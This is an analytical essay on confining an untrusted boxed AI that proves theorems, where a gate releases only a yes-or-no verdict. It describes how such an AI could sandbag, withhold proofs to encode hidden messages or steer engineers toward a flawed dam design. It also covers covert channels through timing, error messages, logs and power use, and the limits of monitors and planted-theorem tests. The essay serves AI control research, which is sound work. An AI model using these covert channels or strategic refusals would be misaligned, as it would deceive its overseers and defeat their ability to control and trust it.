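In the strictest arrangement, the gate releases no proof, so it doesn't have to choose among them. People write the theorem before the prover starts. The prover sends a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the gate reports a single *verdict bit*, which is "yes" if the checker accepted a proof and "no" otherwise. The gate then destroys the proof. The proof's names, padding and route no longer matter, because nobody outside sees them.

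In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano first considered a filter that passes on any valid solution. He rejected it because a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also contain a threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence. His second filter reports only success or failure. He thought its advantage was that people can list everything the AI could do, so the AI is unlikely to come up with something they haven't considered.

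Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar design in a dialogue about what he called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics.) In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob objects to each version. When she proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link, he worries about the radio waves its circuits give off. When she puts it inside three layers of simulation, he says it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. She then limits the answers to a few bits that arrive at a fixed time, and would ask the AI which of two policies is better for the world. Bob replies that the AI could use its answer to steer the future towards a hostile AI.

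Alice finally suggests that the AI should prove only theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work but thinks it would be useless.

Alice's last change shortens the answer and also restricts which answer the AI can give. The choice between two policies was also a single bit, but nobody could check it, so the AI could give either answer. With a sound checker, the AI can't get a 1 for a false theorem.

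Destroying the proof prevents anyone from reading it later, but it also prevents rechecking. Rechecking matters because proof checkers can have bugs, although one participant in the 2010 discussion of Christiano's post claimed that bug-free ones already existed. After the Lean bugs of 2026, a keeper with only an old "yes" couldn't have told whether the prover had exploited one of them. The keeper would have had to ask again, and the prover might have refused. A compromise is to keep the proof in a sealed store that only new checkers can read, and to let each recheck report one more bit.

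### What the prover still controls

A prover without a proof can't affect the verdict. Christiano said that an AI in this position "has literally no agency". The only way a prover with a proof can change the verdict is by withholding the proof, which turns a "yes" into a "no".

The gate can get a little more information from the prover by also accepting a proof that the theorem is false. It then reports "proved", "refuted" or "nothing". Three outputs could carry up to 1.6 bits, but the prover can't choose freely among them. As long as the axioms don't contradict each other, a theorem and its negation can't both have proofs, so for any given theorem the prover can choose between at most two reports, which is still at most one bit.

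A commenter under Christiano's post objected that no such filter can be secure, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some statements will make it misbehave. Others replied that the objection confuses finding a proof with checking one. Gödel showed that some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. A program that searches for proofs may run forever on such a statement, but a checker only has to read the file it is given and reject any step that breaks a rule.

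### Answer time

The capacity is one bit only if recipients see nothing except the verdict. Suppose the prover has ten minutes, and the gate reports "yes" as soon as a valid proof arrives. A recipient with a clock that shows seconds can distinguish 600 arrival times. Together with "no" at the deadline, that makes 601 outcomes, or about 9.2 bits. A prover that finds its proof in the first few seconds can wait until the 417th second to send the number 417. Other rules give different totals:

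| When the gate reports | Possible outcomes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" at once, to the millisecond; "no" at the deadline | 600,001 | 19.2 bits |
| "Yes" at once, to the second; "no" when the prover gives up | 1,200 | 10.2 bits |
| "Yes" at once, to the second; "no" at the deadline | 601 | 9.2 bits |
| "Yes" at the end of the current minute; "no" at the deadline | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| "Yes" only after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 10 minutes; "no" at the deadline | 6 | 2.6 bits |
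| Always at the deadline | 2 | 1 bit |

Christiano's filter follows the last rule. The deadline also has to cover checking, because a prover can write a proof that takes a long time to check. The gate could accept proofs for ten minutes, allow five more for checking, and report at exactly fifteen minutes. If the checker hasn't finished by then, the gate reports "no".

Many systems can't wait like this. A web server would be too slow to use if it delayed every page for as long as the slowest page might take. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) offers a compromise, a *mitigator* that delays a system's outputs so that their timing carries only a limited amount of information. It can meet any limit, but stricter limits make the system slower.

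Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the method to services that answer requests. The mitigator predicts how long each answer will take and holds early answers back until the predicted time. As long as every answer is ready by then, an observer learns almost nothing from the timing. If an answer is late, the mitigator moves to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the predicted time. An observer can learn something from each switch, but repeated doubling soon reaches the longest time an answer can take, so there are few switches. In a test on a web page, loading took about 30 per cent longer, and the timing of 100,000 requests could reveal at most 850 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per request.

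This limit comes from counting the possible patterns of output times, so it also holds for a prover that delays its answers on purpose. For M questions of the same type that take at most T seconds each, the formula in Zhang and colleagues reduces to log₂(M + 1) × (log₂(T + 1) + 1) bits. A gate that answered 1,000 questions with a limit of ten minutes each could leak about 102 bits through timing, compared with over 9,200 if it revealed the time of each "yes" to the second. If the gate always waited for the deadline, the timing would leak nothing, but 1,000 questions asked one after another would take nearly seven days. People who need a boxed AI to prove a theorem have probably already waited much longer than that, so the fixed deadline is usually the better choice.

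### Error messages, crashes, logs and resource use

Checkers normally explain why they rejected a proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA in which AI systems submit proofs to a checker and revise them until they pass. The planned software returns "informative error messages for invalid proofs". These messages are harmless if only the prover sees them, but if people can read them, they give the prover another way to communicate with people. When a Lean file refers to a lemma that doesn't exist, the error message repeats the lemma's name, and the prover can choose an English sentence as the name. This works even if the prover has no proof and so can't influence the verdict.

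A prover may also be able to crash the checker, for example with a file that uses up the checker's memory. If recipients can tell a crash from an ordinary "no", they see three possible outcomes instead of two. The gate should therefore report "no" for everything except an accepted proof, and a separate program should send the report so that it arrives on time even after a crash.

Logs are easy to overlook because engineers keep them for good reasons. If a log records the size of each submitted file, up to 8,000 bytes, the prover can choose the size to send another 13 bits to anyone who reads the log, including an auditor. Keepers can instead test the gate beforehand with proofs from a trusted source, then destroy both the proofs and the logs from real runs.

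The prover could also send a message through its use of electricity and processor time. It could calculate at full power in some minutes and sit idle in others. Anyone who read the power meter once a minute for ten minutes would receive ten bits. If the keepers rented the computer by the second, the bill could encode a number, much as in Lampson's example, but a fixed price would prevent this.

Programs that share a computer can also affect one another's speed. Cock, Ge and colleagues examined this on seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. They noted that a well-designed kernel can provably eliminate *storage channels*, in which one program leaves information in memory or files for another. Timing channels were still beyond formal analysis when they wrote, so they measured two of them, using 2,000 hours of observations. One ran through the cache, a small, fast memory that programs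 share. A designer can avoid that channel by giving the prover its own computer.

### The dispute over usefulness

In the dialogue, Bob objects that people rarely need to know only that a particular theorem has a proof. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how the answer would save the world. He says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he has worked on the theory of safe AI, have almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted without also knowing whether it was provable, except for perhaps a week at a time. If Alice's box had always been available, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems.

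Christiano claimed that learning that a solution exists is "almost as helpful" as having the solution itself, because people can spell out the solution by asking repeated yes-or-no questions. That would take thousands of verdicts, and it depends on honest answers, which his scheme couldn't guarantee. His argument is no reason to think that a single verdict is worth much.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worried that a powerful language model might write what it predicts a hostile superintelligence would write. They considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs from it, but thought this was unlikely to work because people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. They also expected any method of verification to have vulnerabilities, especially if a human ever sees the output. Releasing only a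 yes or no largely deals with the danger to human readers, but it doesn't let people state more problems as theorems.

Dalrymple is more hopeful about formally specifying what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. ARIA's programme set out to challenge the claim that nobody can do this. Experts on power grids or epidemics would build mathematical models of their systems with AI assistance, and teams of people would audit the models. A specification could then limit the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The plan's success would depend on how well the models match reality, which a proof checker can't test.

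### When a yes is enough

Bob's argument is weakest for software. Suppose a company has written a program that controls a medical device, along with a formal specification of what the program must do. It wants to know whether the program meets the specification for every possible input. The company can run the program without seeing the proof, so it only needs to hear "yes". *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis, explains that such proofs are rare for software in everyday use because they have taken experts so much effort.

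AI systems can now do much of this work. Kan and Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. Without human help, the agents proved all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules. They also proved 217 lemmas about standard libraries of the programming language Rust, including the locks that stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. Human proofs of the Iris lemmas had already been published, so the model may have seen some in training. But the agents also proved all 318 lemmas in another collection, of which earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight.

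*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that also uses an off-the-shelf model. It proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements on which the correctness of programs depends, and all 189 tasks in a second set. The statements themselves are now in short supply, because writing one takes expertise in programming, specification and theorem proving. Benchmarks of this kind therefore contain only hundreds of tasks. This supports Hubinger and colleagues, and Bob's remark about where the work lies, although both were discussing other kinds of problems.

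A "yes" also means only that the specification was met, and the specification may leave out something important. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that drops duplicate entries meets it. Someone other than the untrusted prover has to write the specification, because the prover could otherwise send a message through its choice of theorem.

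AI agents still struggle with large programs. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module software projects in Lean. The best agent met over 80 per cent of the individual specifications but couldn't keep whole projects consistent. If a gate gave one verdict on an entire project, a single missing proof would make it "no", and the keepers wouldn't learn which part had failed. Separate verdicts would be more useful, but each would give the prover another bit it could use to send a message.

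In one test, *Vero* also asks the agents to write the programs themselves, which is how many people would like to use AI. The strict gate doesn't allow this. A program written by an untrusted AI can carry thousands of bits in its names and structure, and once people run it, it can do anything the specification doesn't forbid. The same applies to the AI-trained controllers in Dalrymple's plan. A verdict bit limits the leak to one bit only if people or trusted tools wrote the program.

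The strict gate also makes sense only for theorems that less dangerous systems can't prove. The agents in these tests run on models that companies already sell to the public. If one of those models can verify a program, the program's owner has no reason to consult an AI too dangerous to let out of its box.

### When people need more than the verdict

Mathematicians often want the understanding that a proof gives more than the result itself, and a "yes" leaves that out. Auslander (2008) writes that mathematics is "not just about 'results'" and describes it as a process that combines definitions, conjectures, examples and proofs. A commenter under Christiano's post asked what people could do with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they couldn't do by assuming it. Another replied that such a proof would almost certainly require understanding deeper and more general structures. Andrew Wiles's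 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, made great progress on the modularity conjecture, which other mathematicians proved in full a few years later. If Wiles's proof had gone into Alice's box, mathematicians would have learnt that Fermat was right but nothing about modularity.

A "yes" would still have some value. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who trusted the gate could immediately accept them all as theorems.

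In other cases people need an object that the proof contains. A railway that learns only that a conflict-free timetable exists still doesn't know when to run its trains. Similarly, a programmer who learns only that a program fails its specification knows that the program or the specification is wrong, but not where to look, and will want an input on which the program fails. If the gate releases such an input, the prover can choose which one from all the inputs that make the program fail. When the input is a 64-bit number and half of all such numbers cause a failure, that choice can carry 63 bits.

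## What refusals and the choice of theorems give away

Even when a gate releases only a yes or no, a prover can turn a "yes" into a "no" by withholding a proof it has. This conveys at most one bit per theorem, but people would probably ask a boxed AI many questions, and its refusals can add up to a long message. They can also affect which questions people ask next.

### Why a refusal is a signal

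Database researchers have run into the same problem. A hospital might let outsiders ask for totals and averages but keep each patient's data secret. It can use an auditor, a program that refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal one patient's value. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example in which a user has learnt that three secret numbers add up to 15. The user asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The user can now conclude that all three numbers are 5, because only then would the answer have revealed a number. The thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* calls this leak through refusals a "fundamental problem".

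A later answer can make a refusal more informative. In another of Shmatikov's examples, three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone work out a number to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so they are both close to 0 or both close to 100. It then gives the sum of the second and third, which is 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

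According to Shmatikov, a refusal leaks nothing about the data if an outsider could have predicted it from the questions and earlier answers alone. An auditor can meet this condition by also refusing some harmless questions. A boxed prover generally can't, because people could predict its refusals only if they already knew which theorems it can prove, in which case they wouldn't need to ask it.

The auditor at least follows a known rule, while a prover can choose its refusals to encode a message. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was unable to prove a theorem or chose not to. One commenter under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* objected that an AI that may fail to answer can therefore send "choosable bits".

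### Counting refusals

Suppose people submit n theorems and the prover can prove m of them. It must answer "no" to the other n − m. For each of the m provable theorems, it can answer "yes" or "no", which makes 2ᵐ possible patterns of answers, so its refusals can carry at most m bits.

An accomplice can read such a message without knowing which theorems the prover could have proved. The accomplice could count how many of ten theorems were proved and read an even number as 0 and an odd number as 1. If the prover can prove even one of the ten, it can always send the right bit by delivering or withholding that proof. For a longer message, the two could use many overlapping groups of theorems, picked at random, with one bit for each group. A prover that can prove 60 of 100 theorems could then send any 50-bit message, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the groups make some message impossible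 to send. The two would still need a shared code that specifies the groups.

If the gate also accepts refutations, the limit is still one bit per statement, but the prover can choose whether to answer or refuse on more statements. If it can prove 40 of 100 conjectures and refute another 35, its refusals can carry 75 bits instead of 40. People can also get up to 75 results instead of 40.

The keepers have to add up the bits from all their questions, including those they ask different copies of the prover. If a gate hid every proof but gave verdicts on 157 provable theorems, the prover could send as much information as it could through the single proof in the worked example above. At ten questions a day, that would take 16 days.

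### A batch of 100 theorems

The gate can reduce the total by releasing less than the full list of verdicts. Suppose people submit 100 theorems and the prover can prove them all. Four possible rules are:

| What the gate releases | Most the refusals can carry | What people learn if one proof is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict on each theorem | 100 bits | 99 particular theorems are true |
| Only the number proved | 6.7 bits | At least 99 of the 100 are true, but not which |
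| "Yes" if all 100 are proved, otherwise "no" | 1 bit | Nothing about any theorem |
| Each verdict, but with each "yes" changed to "no" at random half the time | About 32 bits | About 50 particular theorems are true |

If the gate releases only the number proved, there are 101 possible outputs, from 0 to 100, so the output carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. The count is enough for someone who wants to know roughly how reliable a collection of conjectures is, but it is less useful to an engineer with 100 safety requirements, who needs to know which one the program may fail.

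The all-or-nothing rule has the smallest capacity but works badly for hard theorems. If an honest prover had a 90 per cent chance of proving each theorem, independently of the others, it would prove all 100 only once in about 38,000 batches. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each, it would prove the whole batch only 37 per cent of the time. As a compromise, the gate could divide the batch into ten groups of ten and give one verdict per group. The refusals could then carry 10 bits, and people would lose ten results instead of 100 if one proof were missing.

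When the theorems are related, the gate can sometimes reduce the capacity without losing any results. Suppose the 100 theorems state that a program works for inputs of up to 10 characters, up to 20, and so on up to 1,000. A proof for 500 characters also covers all the shorter inputs. If the gate fills in those verdicts itself, the prover can vary only the greatest length it proves. There are again 101 outputs, but this time people know which theorems are true.

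### Suppressing answers at random

Under the last rule in the table, the gate tosses a coin whenever the checker accepts a proof, and reports "yes" only if the coin lands heads. The prover can't turn a "no" into a "yes", and half of its yeses come out as "no". Information theorists call this a Z-channel, in which a 0 always arrives as a 0 but a 1 arrives as a 0 with some probability p.

*Two-stage coding over the Z-channel* (Lebedev, Lebedev and Polyanskii, 2020) gives the channel's capacity as log₂(1 + (1 − p) × p^(p/(1 − p))). For p = ½ the exponent is 1, so the capacity is log₂(1 + ½ × ½) = log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits per theorem. To reach this rate, the prover would deliver only about two proofs in five, because the coin can change a "yes" to a "no" but not the reverse.

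An accomplice could receive these 32 bits almost without error in a long message, but one who is willing to guess may get more out of the verdicts. Whatever the prover does, a "yes" has a probability of at most ½ and a "no" of at most 1, so one verdict can multiply the accomplice's chance of guessing a secret by at most ½ + 1 = 1.5. Over 100 theorems the limit is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or 58.5 bits. By this stricter measure, the coin is worse than asking about 50 theorems and releasing every verdict, which also gives people 50 results but limits the leak to 50 bits.

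Random suppression also stops working if people repeat their questions. If the gate tosses a new coin each time and people ask about a theorem ten times, a prover that always delivers its proof has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting at least one "yes" through. People then recover the results they had lost, but the prover's capacity also rises again, to 0.99 bits per theorem. If recipients see all ten verdicts on every theorem, the prover can send even more by varying its answers from one request to the next. For 100 theorems, that gives 1,000 verdicts at 0.32 bits each, which can carry about 322 bits, more than three times as much as 100 verdicts without a coin.

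The gate could store the result of each coin toss and repeat its earlier answer when people resubmit a theorem. But people might reword the theorem, perhaps by adding "and 1 = 1", and the gate would treat it as new and toss another coin. The gate could catch simple rewordings, but no program can recognise every pair of equivalent statements. The rule is therefore safe only if people fix their list of theorems in advance and don't return to any theorem on it.

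### Who chooses the questions

If people write the list of theorems before the prover starts, its refusals affect which of those theorems people can rely on, but not what is on the list. With 20 theorems, the prover can send at most 20 bits by choosing which ones to refuse.

If people instead choose each question in light of the previous answers, twenty questions still have at most 2²⁰ patterns of answers, so the capacity is again 20 bits. But the prover can do more with those bits, because its refusals help determine which theorems people ask about. The questions they might ask, across all possible runs of answers, can cover 1,048,575 different theorems, of which they will ask about only 20.

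Suppose a team designs a program to control the gates of a dam and asks whether it meets a safety specification. The prover finds a proof but withholds it. The team assumes that its design has a flaw, changes it and asks again. After five refusals, the prover delivers a proof for the sixth design, which has a weakness that the specification doesn't cover. People wrote every design and the checker made no mistake, but the prover chose which design they stopped at. This tactic is sometimes called strategic non-cooperation. The team wrote the sixth design in response to the refusals, so it might never have existed if they had written a fixed list of designs at the start.

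The prover would have far more freedom if it could propose the theorems itself. Alice suggests this at the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, when she wonders if the AI could show researchers the form of a *tiling agent*, an AI design that can build successors with the same goals. Bob replies that he would now be very worried, because the AI might hide a trick of decision theory in the design that lets it take over. Researchers have already found several flaws it might use, such as susceptibility to blackmail. He thinks the suggestion gives the AI a wide channel and many ways to influence how people build future AIs.

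The checker doesn't protect against this, because the theorem about the design could be true. The theorem's statement can also hide a message, for example in a 100-digit number.

As a middle course, people could write a long list of theorems and let the prover choose which to prove. If it picks 10 from a list of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections, so its choice can carry about 78 bits. If people had picked the ten themselves, the prover could have sent at most 10 bits.

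### Telling inability from refusal

The keepers would have less to fear from refusals if they could detect them. But Taylor, Black and colleagues found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that researchers can train AI models to underperform on purpose in ways that testers can't reliably detect.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains the reasoning behind a test psychologists use to detect people who fake a poor memory. On 100 questions with two options each, someone who remembers nothing will get about 50 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 20 right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. This test doesn't work on a boxed prover, because the checker blocks wrong answers. A prover that withholds every proof scores zero, the same as one that knows nothing.

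#### Planted theorems

The keepers can plant some theorems that they have already proved in secret. If the prover fails to prove one of these, they have reason to be suspicious. Suppose 10 of the 100 theorems are planted and the prover can't tell which. If it withholds 20 proofs at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one belongs to a planted theorem. But if it withholds a single proof, the chance is only 10 per cent, and it can still send 6.7 bits by choosing which proof to withhold, or withholding none.

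A more serious difficulty is that people can plant only theorems they can prove, which are likely to be easy. A prover that withholds only hard proofs would pass the test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained for research to behave much like this. The models review code and withhold only the vulnerabilities that are hard to find.

People can construct some hard theorems whose proofs they already know. For example, anyone who multiplies two large secret primes can easily prove that the product has a factor in a certain range, while others would have to find the factor first. But a theorem like this looks artificial, so the prover might recognise it as a test. It would also reveal little about the prover's ability in other areas of mathematics.

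The keepers could also give a fresh copy of the prover a hard theorem that another copy has proved. If the fresh copy fails, it may be withholding the proof, or its search may have been unlucky. Copies that follow the same plan would all refuse the same theorems, so this test would not expose them.

#### Other provers and difficulty estimates

Giving the same list of theorems to several different AIs limits how much information one AI can send through refusals, even if nobody detects a refusal. The gate can report "yes" if any of them delivers a proof, without revealing which one did. One AI can then suppress a result only if none of the others proves it. If a boxed AI can prove all 100 theorems and the other AIs deliver proofs of 70 of them, its refusals can carry at most 30 bits.

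But the remaining 30 theorems are the reason for using the boxed AI. To check its answers on them, people would need another AI that is just as capable and may be just as untrustworthy. Such AIs might independently settle on the same refusals, particularly if they have similar goals. Honest AIs would agree because they all report the truth, but dishonest ones may agree too if one lie clearly serves their goals best.

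If people knew how difficult each theorem was, they could compare the number of refusals with the number they would expect from an honest prover. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) uses a simple mathematical model of an AI agent to build statistical tests that distinguish deliberate underperformance from incompetence. For real theorems, the expected number of refusals is hard to estimate, because a theorem's statement may not show how difficult it is to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

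A prover could hide a message in its refusals even if people had a good estimate of how many theorems an honest prover would prove. Suppose they expect about 80 of the 100, give or take four. A prover that can prove 80 but delivers only 76 proofs would not look suspicious. It could choose which four to withhold in 1,581,580 ways, so its choice could encode up to 20 bits.

#### Rewards

Under Christiano's scheme of rewards and punishments, the keepers punish any copy that doesn't deliver a proof, so they don't have to tell inability from refusal. They punish even an honest copy if its task is impossible, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis in one bit. The incentive still works, because a copy that has a proof does better by delivering it.

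The scheme is again weak against a prover that cares more about what happens afterwards than about its punishment. One commenter pointed out that an AI that took over the world might find a way to undo the punishment. Christiano thought the scheme could work for an AI whose goals cover only a limited period, since it would gain nothing from a later takeover. The keepers would still have to know that their AI had such goals.

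#### Redundant questions

People can sometimes choose questions so that the answers expose or correct a false "no". Suppose they know a program has exactly one fault and ask whether it is in the first half of the code. If the answer is "no", they can ask about the second half. If that answer is also "no", the prover missed or withheld something, but the answers don't show which.

Mathematicians have studied the limits of this method in the *half-lie game*. One player, Paul, tries to identify a secret item by asking yes-or-no questions. The other, Carole, may lie a limited number of times, but only when the true answer is "yes". Carole resembles a prover that can withhold a proof but can't fake one. *Coding with Noiseless Feedback over the Z-channel* (2020) gives a formula for how many items Paul can tell apart with n questions when n is large. If Carole may lie once, the number is about 2ⁿ⁺¹/n,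 which is roughly 105,000 items for 20 questions, compared with about a million if she never lies.

Paul's method depends on a known limit on the number of lies. A boxed prover has no such limit and may refuse every question. It may also be unable to prove a true statement, which has the same effect on Paul's search as a lie.

#### Committing to a plan

To keep the AI from steering their work through refusals, people can write down in advance which question they will ask after each possible sequence of answers. A plan with ten questions has at most 1,024 endings, so people can check beforehand that none would lead them to do something dangerous. A plan with 40 questions can have about a trillion endings, too many to check.

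The prover can still choose among a plan's endings. If it can guess what comes next, it can withhold proofs to reach the ending it prefers, so every ending has to be safe, including those that seem unlikely. A useful plan may also be very hard to write, because researchers often don't know what they will want to ask until they have seen the earlier answers. A plan that covers only what they can foresee may never reach the result they need. After a series of refusals, they will then be tempted to abandon it and write new questions, which lets the prover steer them again.

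## How much influence a few true bits can have

Standard forms, verdict bits and batch rules all limit how many bits a prover can send. A designer who relies on them assumes that a smaller leak does less harm, which is reasonable if the program leaks at random. If a fault in a bank's software reveals one random bit of a customer's 10,000-bit financial record, the recipient learns almost nothing. But a program that understands the record could use a single bit to reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

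Schroeder de Witt calls this the *strategic confinement problem*, and because of it he doubts Lampson's advice to reduce the capacity of any channel that can't be removed.

### Spending one bit on the most damaging fact

A confidential record often contains a few facts that matter far more than the rest, such as a diagnosis or a likely default. A sender and a receiver who both know how the world works can each identify these facts, so the sender doesn't need to use any of the channel's capacity to say which question it is answering. A yes-or-no answer then takes only one bit.

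One objection is that this is ordinary data compression, with common knowledge as the codebook, and that capacity limits already account for every possible code. Schroeder de Witt agrees that it is compression in a sense, but he worries that the sender chooses what to keep based on how much damage it will do.

The number of outputs limits an observer's gain only relative to what he could expect without seeing them. If a gate has two outputs, he can at most double his expected gain, provided that he loses nothing by guessing wrong. Real attacks usually do risk a loss. Suppose a thief would gain £1 million by attacking a bank whose software has a certain flaw, but would lose £100,000 if the flaw weren't there. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 100, an attack loses £89,000 on average, so he doesn't attack. One true bit lets him attack only when the flaw exists. This raises his expected gain from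 nothing to £10,000, so the doubling limit no longer holds.

### When a small leak does mean small harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm only if the designer can also establish at least one of these facts:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is roughly the number of bits it takes on average to convey it.

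A conventional prover such as Vampire isn't strategic, because it follows a published search procedure and has no information about who will read the result. Showing that a boxed AI isn't strategic is much harder. Schroeder de Witt points out that systems that learn their behaviour generally have no complete specification, so nobody can check them against one. If people could show that an AI doesn't plan ahead, they would also have much less reason to box it.

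Lack of shared knowledge can protect against secret messages, for example when the only recipient is a simple scheduling program. It doesn't protect against the influence of the verdict itself. When engineers ask whether a dam's control program meets its specification, the prover learns from their question which fact matters to them, and everyone understands a "yes" without any other code.

The condition on capacity is the most useful of the three. A single verdict can improve someone's chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption key from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to at most 1 in 2¹²⁷, which is still hopeless. An AI also could not send out a copy of itself in twenty verdicts. Schroeder de Witt accepts that reducing capacity works when the harm requires many bits, as in these two cases.

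A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit, and far less if one answer is unlikely. If a flaw exists in one system out of 1,000, the entropy is about 0.011 bits. A gate that randomly changes half of its "yes" answers to "no" can still carry 0.32 bits per theorem, 28 times as much. To get below 0.011 bits, it would have to change about 98 per cent of them, and hardly anyone would use it. Schroeder de Witt concludes that for facts like this, the designer has to remove the channel, not just reduce it.

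Schroeder de Witt also expects the problem to grow as AI systems become more capable. Overseers will have better AI too, but he thinks it will mostly help them monitor messages and reduce capacity, which doesn't necessarily reduce harm. He offers no measurements to support this prediction, and it may be too pessimistic about gates, because a better trusted AI could also help people work out what would happen after each possible output. He himself wants security arguments to cover this by showing which actions remain possible and how bad they could be.

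His examples are about confidential data, which a boxed AI may not have. But it still knows which theorems it can prove, and its keepers don't. Economists have studied a similar situation, in which a seller knows more than the buyers and can stay silent but can't lie.

### What buyers conclude from a seller's silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may make any true statement, such as "at least three", or say nothing. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said so. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number consistent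 with what the seller says, so he does best to reveal the exact number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. The salesman could always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must give the buyer at least as good an opinion of the product as the full truth would. But a buyer who interprets the reports correctly doesn't overrate the product on average, so his opinion must be right every time.

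This works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets buyers verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but a prover can't prove that statement about itself.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers the case where the seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones. Buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one, so they think better of the product than they should. Similarly, when a prover returns no proof, people can't tell whether it withheld one or ran out of time searching.

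The standard model of this comes from accounting. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has one. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) analysed the same uncertainty and found that managers disclose only part of what they know.

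Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate the equation for the value t below which an informed sender stays silent. Without any cost of disclosure, it is

q × (m − t) = (1 − q) × ∫F(x)dx,

where q is the chance that the sender knows nothing, m is the average value, F(x) is the probability that the value is at most x, and the integral runs up to t. The left side measures how much ignorant senders raise the average value behind a silence, and the right side how much informed ones lower it. If every number of apples from 0 to 100 is about equally likely, the equation becomes q × (50 − t) = (1 − q) × t²/200. It gives these results:

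| Chance that the seller doesn't know the number | An informed seller stays silent below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 apples |
| 20% | 31 apples |
| 1% | 9 apples |
| 0% | 0 apples, so every number comes out |

Buyers value a silent seller's box at the number in the second column. If one seller in five is ignorant, an informed seller with two apples can therefore stay silent and get the price of 31 apples. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) notes that senders in Dye's model disclose more when they are more likely to have evidence, and that Grossman's result is the limit as they become certain to have it.

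Buyers with few options can lose out even when they know that the seller is informed. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) describes a buyer who buys only if she expects a quality of at least 75 out of 100. If the seller always reveals the exact quality, he makes the sale a quarter of the time. If he instead says only "at least 50" whenever that is true, she expects an average quality of 75 and buys, so he makes the sale half the time. A seller with a quality of 90 has no reason to say more, because she is already buying.

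Engineers deciding whether to build something are in this buyer's position. If the prover may choose which lower bound on a design's strength to prove, it can prove a vague one that is just good enough. People can prevent this by writing the bound into the theorem beforehand.

Limiting the number of reports also helps the sender. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a gate lets a prover deliver only ten theorems from a list of 1,000, the prover can therefore omit everything on one side of a question, and the limit provides an innocent explanation for the omission.

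Real senders are less predictable than those in these models. Bertomeu and colleagues studied companies' earnings forecasts and found that many contained bad news, which models without random costs would rule out. They attribute this to disclosure costs that vary and that only the manager knows. To interpret silence, investors need to know how common such costs are, which they can estimate from many forecasts. The keepers of a boxed AI have no comparable record from which to estimate its reasons for withholding proofs.

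### Two designs and one proof

Suppose engineers have two designs, A and B, for a chemical plant's control program. Each needs a proved safety lemma before anyone can build it. The engineers write both lemmas, and the prover proves the one for A but delivers nothing for B. Beforehand, they thought B's lemma had a 50 per cent chance of having a proof, and they believe the prover finds 80 per cent of the proofs that exist.

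Out of 100 lemmas like B's, 50 have a proof, and the prover finds 40 of those proofs. It returns nothing for the other 60 lemmas, of which only 10 have a proof. So when it returns nothing for B's lemma, the engineers' estimate of the chance that the lemma has a proof falls from 50 per cent to 10 in 60, or about 17 per cent.

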